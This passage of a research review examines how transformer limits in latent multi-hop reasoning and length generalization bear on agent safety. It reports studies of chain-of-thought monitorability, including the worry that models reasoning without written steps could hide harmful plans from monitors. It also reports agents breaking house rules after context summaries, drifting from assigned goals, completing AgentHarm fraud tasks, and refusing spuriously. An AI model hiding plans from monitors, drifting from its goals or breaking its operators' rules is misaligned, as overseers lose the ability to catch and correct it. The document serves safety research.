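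In another experiment, the prompt included tables with all the facts needed, so the model only had to follow the links between them. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Most of its trouble with natural facts therefore comes from having to recall them along the way. An agent is much better placed if its folder list and policies are in its prompt than if it has to remember them.

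The other experiment compared chaining with adding. When asked for the sum of two numerical facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When asked to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum, they got 7.3% and 36.0%. The extra step is a simple lookup from atomic number to element. Commercial models using ordinary knowledge thus show a gap similar to the one between comparing and chaining in small transformers.

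### Measuring silent reasoning in minutes

Questions about facts cover only a small part of what a model might do without writing out its reasoning. The time horizon is a broader measure. Researchers estimate how long each of many tasks would take a person, have the model answer without a chain of thought, and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. On a suite of benchmarks called *Think Fast*, published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, with an uncertainty range from under 1 minute to 62 minutes.

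OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did too well on the same suite for the measure to give a precise estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT is short for chain of thought) reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. It reliably failed so few tasks that the curve was nearly flat, and the crossing point could have been almost anywhere above 13 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra had almost perfect scores gave 9 minutes instead. The researchers think the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

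The upper end of that range depends heavily on the imaginary failures. One reader objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, and that the data support only a lower limit of about 8 minutes. The objection seems fair. Astra's success rate didn't fall smoothly as tasks got longer, so a single time horizon describes it poorly. It answered every question in a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. It also solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems, up from 39%. But it solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. Its horizon on KenKen was about 15 seconds.

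A 50% success rate is also a low bar for safety, since a company that wants its agent to notice what Atlas contains would presumably want it to do so far more often than half the time. At an 80% success rate, Astra's horizon on the suite falls to between 1 and 2 minutes, with or without the imaginary benchmarks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found a similar jump in mathematics. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on its tests of models before release. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The figure for models tested earlier was at most about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model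 took. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, also based only on mathematics, was 30 minutes, and the horizon for competition mathematics in the *Think Fast* suite was 24 minutes, with a range of 17 to 41. These estimates for mathematics agree reasonably well, but Astra's results on puzzles suggest that they may not apply to other kinds of thinking.

### Why the limit keeps moving

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons for the improvement. It reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, and that some architecture changes also helped. The base model is the network after its first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*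 (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, draganover collects further evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with the ability to reason without a chain of thought.

This weakness may not last. The first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so a developer who makes a better base model should expect better latent reasoning as a by-product. Perplexity has also been improving unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI released for 13 of its models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. At the later rate, half a year brings about as much improvement as three and a half years did at the earlier rate. The figures cover only one company's models, measured on that company's own code, so they may not describe the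 whole field.

The architectural changes bear even more directly on the two-hop circuit. Draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, the design that let small models combine isolated facts. If the report is right, OpenAI's flagship model has a design that at least partly fixes the fault that the chaining hypothesis starts from. The published scores don't show how much of Astra's improvement comes from looping and how much from lower perplexity.

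### What happens to a forecast

Several forecasts in this area have already proved wrong. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. As a test, he predicted that by 2026 they would still be unable to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. A harder version asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time, while Opus 4.5 never did.

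*Think Fast* used far more data and also underestimated the pace of progress. Its median forecast, based on results up to April 2026, was that horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, Astra had almost certainly passed 7 minutes and may have passed 30. The forecast extrapolated a trend, but one based on architecture would have been just as likely to be wrong, since the architecture may have changed too.

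A claim that agents will miss harms they could recognize only by chaining facts should name the model. For GPT-4, the claim would probably have been right for most kinds of facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it would be right in about two cases out of five if folders and rules behaved like atomic numbers and award winners, but there is no particular reason to think they do. "Patient records" might work as a bridge entity the way a country does, because so much text discusses the rules for patient records, or it might work the way a year does. SOCRATES shows that the gap between countries and years can be 75 percentage points within the same generation of models.

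A tester can find out with fairly little effort by asking each new model whether particular folders may leave the company, allowing no written reasoning, and counting only the folders and rules that the model can recall separately. Grouping the results by kind of data would show which kinds the model has most trouble combining. The tester would need to repeat the measurement with each release, and also with prompts as long and cluttered as the agent's real ones, given how much a few hundred irrelevant numbers changed the scores. The chaining hypothesis therefore offers less than it first seemed to, because the architecture now only suggests what to test, and predicting failures requires a new measurement.

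### Two opposite readings for safety

In the Atlas example, the danger comes from weak latent reasoning. A model that reliably made the missing connection without writing out its reasoning would not share the folder. Improvements in two-hop accuracy could therefore prevent some accidents, though this progress may not be good in every respect.

Many safety researchers see this limit as an advantage. If a model can't do much without writing, it has to write out any complicated plan, including a harmful one, in text that people or other models can read. Two-hop questions matter to this argument because they are so simple. A model that needs to write down a single intermediate fact would surely need to write down the stages of a long deception. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this an opportunity for oversight, since monitors can check the reasoning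 for an intent to misbehave. They also warn that this opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

There is good evidence that monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI found in December 2025 that monitors with access to a model's chain of thought did far better than those that saw only its actions and final outputs. In the *Think Fast* suite, GPT-6 Astra monitored for sabotage. With a false alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of cases from the actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning.

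Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Two months later, an OpenAI study he co-authored concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. A model's ability to solve math problems without writing out its reasoning weakens the argument that a harmful plan would have to appear in its text, though it isn't evidence that the model has such a plan.

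The two readings are compatible because they concern different amounts of reasoning. Noticing what is in Atlas takes two hops, while a plan to deceive an overseer over several days would take many more. A model could be good enough at latent reasoning to avoid the accident but still too weak to hide the plan. Gemini 3 Pro may have been near that point, since it scored 60% on two hops and roughly chance on four. Astra appears to be well past that point in mathematics, though not in sudoku.

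The two risks also differ in how easily a developer can reduce them. Making an agent write down what a folder holds before sharing it adds only a few words per action. No equally simple fix works for a model that no longer needs to write its plans down. The developer can ask for an explanation, but it may be accurate but incomplete. If it mentions no harmful plan, that would be weaker evidence that no such plan exists than it was for a model that could not plan without writing.

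## Why do transformers fail on problems longer than those they were trained on?

The length hypothesis starts from transformers' weakness in length generalization, the ability to succeed on inputs or tasks longer than those in training. A job can be long because its input is long, as when the request to share Atlas arrives after 200 pages of email. It can also require more reasoning steps, as when the agent must identify the client from the folder, find that client's contract, and apply the rule it sets. Or it can require more actions, as when the request is the fortieth step of an office move.

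*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, warns that researchers often confuse the amount of text a model can take in with the number of steps a task requires. An agent can take hundreds of actions with a short input if the software around it keeps summarizing what it has done, and a very long input may call for only one action. In practice, input length and the number of steps tend to grow together because every action adds text. Most of the theory concerns longer inputs, and most of the experiments behind it used small transformers trained from scratch.

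### Positions, depth and shortcuts

A transformer needs a way to represent the order of its tokens. One way is to give each position its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. If no training text is longer than 50 tokens, the list for position 51 keeps its random starting values, which carry no useful information. Developers can avoid this by placing short examples at random positions in a longer text, so that every position gets some training.

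Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, took this precaution, and their small transformers still failed at some tasks, including copying sequences with repeated letters. When no letter repeats, as in "a c d b", a model can find the letter it has just written in the original and write the one that follows. This works at any length, and models trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens copied sequences of 50 perfectly. In "a b a a b", however, "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by another "a", so the model has to keep track of its position in the sequence and look up the letter there. Models that learned to do this on short sequences failed on longer ones.

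A transformer's fixed number of layers causes a different failure. Suppose the task is to decide whether a row of digits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The natural method is to go along the row and flip the answer at every 1, but a model with eight layers cannot take 50 steps in sequence before it answers. It could add up all the digits at once instead, but a model that learns to do this on short rows doesn't reliably handle larger totals. Zhou and colleagues' models did no better than chance on rows five or more digits longer than those in training. When the models wrote down the running answer after every 1, with labels on the digits to help them keep their place, all the models trained on rows of up to 40 digits were perfect on rows of 50. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that repeating the layers more times on longer problems also helps.

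Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that a transformer's fixed computation limits what agents can do. A small Llama model performs about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input, however hard the question. They conclude that a model cannot carry out a task that needs more computation than this, or check another agent's work on it. That is reasonable for a single token, but an agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning gets 10,000 passes through the network, and it can also run a program. They offer only an intuition that reasoning models don't escape the limit.

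A model can also learn a shortcut that works only on short problems. Adding two random numbers seldom requires carrying a 1 across many digits, so a model can get nearly every training sum right by looking at a few neighboring digits. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry runs through the whole number. Zhou and colleagues' models could add longer random numbers if the digits were labeled, but failed completely when the carry was longer than any in training. Including more long carries in the training data fixed this. An agent trained only on short jobs could similarly learn to look for rules only in the last few messages, and would then miss a rule given forty messages back.

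### A theory of which tasks generalize

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict on which tasks a transformer will generalize to longer problems than it was trained on. It uses RASP, a programming language in which each line is an operation that a single transformer layer can perform. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops and allows almost no arithmetic on positions. A program may check whether one token comes before another, but not find the token halfway through the text. The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer will probably generalize to longer problems if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data also have to be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

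Models generalized to longer inputs on four tasks with short programs: counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item, and copying without repeats. They failed to generalize on addition, parity (the odd-or-even task) and copying with repeats. Seven tasks are not many, and it is easy to fit a conjecture to known results, so the better evidence comes from changes whose effects the conjecture predicted. Writing the digits of a sum from right to left makes the program shorter, and models that did this could handle longer carries. A model can find the most frequent item in one pass, and when researchers made it write out intermediate steps that had no short program of their own, it did worse on longer inputs than a model that answered directly.

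The conjecture is hard to refute because RASP-L is not defined precisely enough for anyone to prove that a task has no short program. A short program may also be hard to learn. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of computations and is not guaranteed to find a short program even if one exists.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the idea precise with C-RASP, a language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. A C-RASP program can check whether a string of brackets of any length balances, because brackets balance if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. But Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can take a log of each time someone locks or unlocks a folder, with other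 events in between, and work out whether the folder is locked now. The totals aren't enough to tell which came last, and the last lock or unlock may be any distance back.

They also proved that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. The learner sees all inputs up to half of some maximum length and picks roughly the simplest transformer that gets them all right. If the maximum is large enough, that transformer is also right on all inputs up to the full maximum length.

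Real training is much messier, so they trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. They used 17 pattern-recognition tasks that earlier researchers had collected. The models generalized on the 13 tasks that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably don't, one of which is the lock problem in abstract form. An answer counted as correct only if the model was right at every step, so occasional slips may explain some of these failures. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the same theory to explain persistent glitches that others had seen on tasks like the lock problem.

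Researchers used to have to find a program, or prove that none exists, separately for each task. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that determines whether such a program exists for any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. The procedure can distinguish between tasks as similar as recognizing strings built from "ab" and "bbaa" and recognizing strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers generalize much better on one of these tasks than on the other, and no earlier theory explained why. Tracking a document from draft to approved to sent is also a task of this kind, so the theory may eventually apply to agents.

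Theory will probably not tell developers how long their training examples should be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can calculate the required length for C-RASP programs in general, even those with only two layers. An algorithm can calculate it for transformers that compute with fixed precision, as real ones do, but in the worst case the length grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound instead of an exponential one by measuring the length of the examples after compression.

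All this is good evidence that trained transformers have the weakness, but the theory barely covers the models that run agents. Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers transformers trained from scratch, either without position information or with a learned list of numbers for each position. Many large models encode position in other ways. They have also trained on so much text that it is hard to say which problems are longer than those they have seen. When they write out their reasoning, they often break a task that has no short program into steps that each have a short program. C-RASP also applies only to exactly defined tasks, and "do not let patient records leave the company" is not exactly defined.

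### Multiplication in 2023

The best-known early tests of large models used multiplication. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied two 3-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. With 4-digit numbers, it was right 4% of the time, according to a summary of the same study (Dziri, 2023, *Faith and fate*). Showing GPT-4 examples with written steps raised the 3-digit score to 92%, but scores on the largest problems stayed near zero.

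Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to rule out too little training as the cause of failure. The model became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. The result was the same when the training included written steps.

Their explanation was that the models matched fragments of solutions they had already seen. Working out 7 × 49, for example, includes the fragment "7 × 9 is 63, write 3 and carry 6". The fragments needed for problems the model got right had appeared more often in the training data than those needed for problems it got wrong. That is only a correlation, and common fragments might be easier. But the models' written steps also suggest that the models were not really calculating. Among correct answers to 4-digit by 2-digit multiplication problems, 82.3% had at least one mistake in the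 written steps.

Dziri and colleagues also tried to induce grokking. They kept training GPT-3 long after its accuracy on familiar sizes had leveled off, for 420,000 steps on bare answers and 30,000 on worked solutions, at a cost of about $90,000. It got no better at larger problems. They suspected that multiplication was too hard for grokking to appear. But grokking may not have helped even if it had appeared, because in the experiments with invented facts it never taught the ordinary transformers to chain facts they had seen only in isolation.

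These results are dated because GPT-3 and GPT-4 were not trained to reason at length, as later models are. The claim that written steps could not solve the problem soon needed to be tested again.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran that test on reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

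Every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell to nearly zero accuracy once the puzzles were large enough. Near that size, the models used fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help.

The number of moves a puzzle requires does not predict well where the models failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In Tower of Hanoi, it made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models had little chance to learn them.

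In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. River crossings with six or more pairs of people have no solution with a three-person boat, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing when they didn't solve them. In a replication of the Hanoi test, a model stopped partway and remarked that the pattern continues. Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they did this with very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

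Lawsen is right about the impossible puzzles, but the models had already failed solvable river crossings with three pairs. The argument about output length is less convincing, because Lawsen estimates that 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen suggests they cut their answers short before they had to. The programs show that the models had the right procedure, but Shojaee and colleagues had already given it to them, and the models did no better. Both sets of results would make sense if the models knew what to do and made mistakes while doing it.

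Some newer models show the same pattern. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that most open-weight models do well on Hanoi with three to five disks and fail completely with six or more. GPT-5 scored 72% on the benchmark's hard part, which covers many kinds of problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and also describes a sharp collapse. The thresholds have probably moved since, given that GPT-6 Astra can follow ten links in a lookup task without writing out intermediate steps.

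Lawsen's workaround may matter more for agents than the thresholds do, because an agent that can run code doesn't have to list the 32,767 moves for 15 disks. Tools can also help with length more generally. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that an external memory let state space models, an alternative to transformers, solve far longer problems, although the gain on Hanoi was smaller. But an agent can't easily write a program to decide whether the fortieth step of an office move breaks a rule.

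### How small errors add up

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length at which half of all attempts succeed:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Replacing 0.5 with another success rate gives the length for that rate.

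| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same reliability. The last column matters most for safety. An agent that is 99.9% accurate at each step completes 693 steps half the time, but it can complete only 10 steps with 99% reliability.

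Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. They gave models a number for each word in a list, then had them add up the numbers for a series of those words. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single response with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If the steps were independent, this would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude, a difference that would hardly show up in a test of single steps.

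### When errors are not independent

Agents can sometimes correct their mistakes. Suppose an agent that is on track goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability c. The share of runs that are on track then settles at

c / (c + ε)

instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues derived a limit of this form but assumed that a model recovers only by luck, which makes c tiny. If an agent checks its work, so that c is 9% while ε is 1%, then 90% of runs are on track at any point in a long task. This is less comforting for safety. An agent can correct a wrong sum, but it can't take back a folder that the contractor has already downloaded. For harm that can't be undone, c is zero.

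Mistakes can also be concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of all tasks and has a 2% risk of a mistake at every step of the other half. The average risk per step is 1%, so the simple formula predicts that about 0.1% of 693-step tasks will succeed, when in fact half of them will.

Correction and concentration make long tasks go better than the formula predicts, but one mistake can also lead to another. In a second experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn and asked for the running total without written reasoning. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Its accuracy per turn also fell over the run, which the formula doesn't account for.

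To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. A possible reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. The researchers also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one for online shopping.

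Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each answer from scratch. Removing the earlier turns from the input also reduced self-conditioning in models that did not reason.

So the formula can be wrong in either direction, depending on the task and how the agent works. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

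Self-conditioning is a plausible way for the risk per step to rise, as the length hypothesis requires, although the experiment measured wrong totals rather than unsafe actions. Testers could adapt it by making the same request to share the Atlas folder after forty harmless steps and, separately, after forty steps in which the agent appears to have broken minor rules. If the agent shares the folder more often only in the second case, the cause is its earlier lapses rather than the length of the job. The difference should be smaller for an agent that reasons before every action.

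## Do agents act less safely as their tasks and contexts grow longer?

A long history can make an agent worse at its job. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a 2025 study of web agents whose success rate fell from 40 to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came within a long history. The information they needed was still in their input, but they lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. Newer agents cope far better with long tasks, but the example shows why the length hypothesis is hard to test, because an agent too confused to find the Atlas folder can't share it. To support the hypothesis, an experiment has to show that agents break the rules more often while still being able to do the job.

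### Refusals after 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured both. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to do harmful things with simulated tools, such as committing fraud or spreading disinformation, and also tested similar harmless tasks. They chose the easiest versions, which name the first tool to use and spell out the steps, so that difficulty would not hide the effect of length. Then they added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding: random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

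The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task. The harm score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completed.

| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell to a third |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to 40% | Fell sharply |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Dipped slightly, then rose | Rose slightly, then fell back |
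| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Very high throughout | Low throughout |

The 40% for Grok 4 Fast comes from the paper's results section, but the abstract gives a final figure of about 10%. By either figure, Grok 4 Fast refused less often as contexts grew, while GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. A forecast that long contexts weaken safety would have been right about Grok 4 Fast's refusals but wrong about GPT-4.1-nano's. It would also have been wrong about the harm either model did, because both became much worse at completing tasks of any kind.

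GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals probably don't mean it had become more careful. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. The model refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, while its ability to do the tasks kept falling.

DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest test because it remained nearly as capable as before. Up to 50,000 tokens, it refused slightly less often and completed slightly more of the harmful tasks, as the length hypothesis predicts. But the effect reversed as the padding approached the model's context limit.

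GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast could handle more padding when it came before the task. The most dramatic figures come from placing the padding after the task, which is less realistic. In the office move, for example, the request to share Atlas comes last. Some of the refusals may have come from filters run by the companies that host the models.

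### Ordinary work can make agents safer

Random tokens are a poor substitute for the history an agent builds up during real work, such as an office move. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) instead had agents complete up to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking an account balance or listing files, before a user asked for something harmful. They tested each of 400 harmful requests at eight points, from the start of a session to after the twentieth task.

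All seven models acted safely more often after 20 tasks than at the start, with gains of 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 6% to 58%, and more than half of that gain came after a single task. Gemma 4 26B improved the least, from 83% to 92%. The same kind of task history raised safety on AgentHarm by an average of 23 points.

Loss of competence doesn't explain the improvement in safety. On two tests of ordinary tool use, no model's score fell by more than 4 points after 20 real tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that a series of routine requests brings out a more cautious "agent persona". As evidence, they report that safety still improved when they replaced the agents' responses in the history with unrelated text. But in this experiment, some of the apparent safety may just be a failure to use tools. With its responses replaced, Llama 3.1 8B's safety rate on AgentHarm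 rose from 35% to 89%, while its score on one of the tool-use tests fell from 82% to 53%.

The study tested only open-weight models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the safest one had the least room to improve, so the effect could be small in the best commercial agents. Still, the study is clear evidence against the simple hypothesis that longer histories make agents less safe, because its agents stayed competent and did less harm as their histories grew.

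### House rules in a long history

Both studies used requests that a model can recognize as harmful from its training. The Atlas rule is different if the agent knows it only from a document it read at the start of the job.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether agents keep following rules of that kind. An agent investigating a fault in a web application read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. In one version, Gamage also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all.

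In that version, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Two other models showed the same pattern, while a fourth, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly all the rules throughout. A company that checked its agent's output only for incident numbers would have missed the bullet points.

Gamage attributes the decline to the policy file receiving less of the model's attention as the context fills. The number of turns made no measurable difference, but failures increased with the number of tokens. In two other models, however, replacing the added cloud tools with neutral ones of similar length removed 62 to 100% of the cloud tools' effect, so most of that effect came from their subject matter rather than their length.

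The agent may also keep following requirements because it can copy them from its earlier responses. Each response with an incident number gives it an example for the next one, whereas an absence of bullet points is much less noticeable.

This is the best evidence here for the length hypothesis, because the agents kept doing the job while breaking more of the prohibitions. But the violations, such as using bullet points, were harmless. Gamage argues that agents would also increasingly break a ban on disclosing internal server names, since it too suppresses something the model would naturally write, but leaves testing this to a later experiment.

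### Rules lost in a summary

A rule can also disappear from the agent's input. When a history gets too long, the software around the model, which Chen and colleagues call the harness in their survey of long agent tasks, replaces the older parts with a short summary. A summary of the office move might list the 39 folders already dealt with and leave out the rule about patient records, which had not come up yet.

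*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after their history is summarized. Each test stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke a rule while the full history was available. After one summary, they broke rules in 30% of runs on average. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

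An independent language model checked which summaries still contained the rule. Some of the summaries came from runs in which an attacker had tried to get the rule removed. Agents never broke the rule when it was still in the summary, but broke it 38% of the time when it was missing.

Violations of company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing lawyers at other firms, rose from zero to 50% after the agents' context was summarized. Without any rule, the agents took the forbidden action 47% of the time, because emailing a lawyer at another firm is normally helpful. This suggests that most of them had not become reckless. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, rose by only 6 percentage points, since models often refuse those requests without being reminded.

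Even GLM-5.1's perfect score depended on the summary. When it acted on summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it broke company-specific rules 53% of the time, compared with 7% when it used its own. A safety test of the model alone would not reveal this, because how safely a model acts can depend on its harness.

Chen also tried to separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a longer history. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule when given the full history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and it never did so when Chen put the rule back. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused the failures, but it covers only one model, and a history of 5,900 tokens is too short to show whether length has an effect at 100,000.

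Longer jobs still carry more of this risk because they need more summaries. After four rounds of summarizing, the violation rate reached 78%. But copying the rule back into the context after each summary took only about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

These failures are weak evidence that the limits of transformers can predict how agents fail. The theory of length generalization concerns models that have the whole input but process it wrongly, whereas these agents acted without the rule in their input. The only model limit involved is how much text the model can practically take in.

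### Inheriting another agent's habits

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund, where an agent had to choose between stocks that made more money and stocks of companies with lower carbon emissions. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

In one experiment, the agent had a system prompt instructing it to maximize profits, but it also received emails and news articles urging it to care about emissions. Over 30 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o reached drift scores above 0.9. Telling the agents that profit was their only goal nearly eliminated the drift, so much of it may have come from an unclear instruction rather than length.

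In a harder experiment, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to their main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of responses replaced. They conclude that agents drift mainly because they copy patterns from their own history. The second result is only suggestive, since an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, and the score counts a failure to trade as drift.

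Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and generally made the drift worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the correct goal.

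The two histories were about equally long, so length can't explain why the same model kept to its goal in one and not in the other. The result resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simple addition, although reasoning first protected models less reliably here. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the new goal only if it could reason first. In the experiment with a temporary goal, it drifted with or without reasoning.

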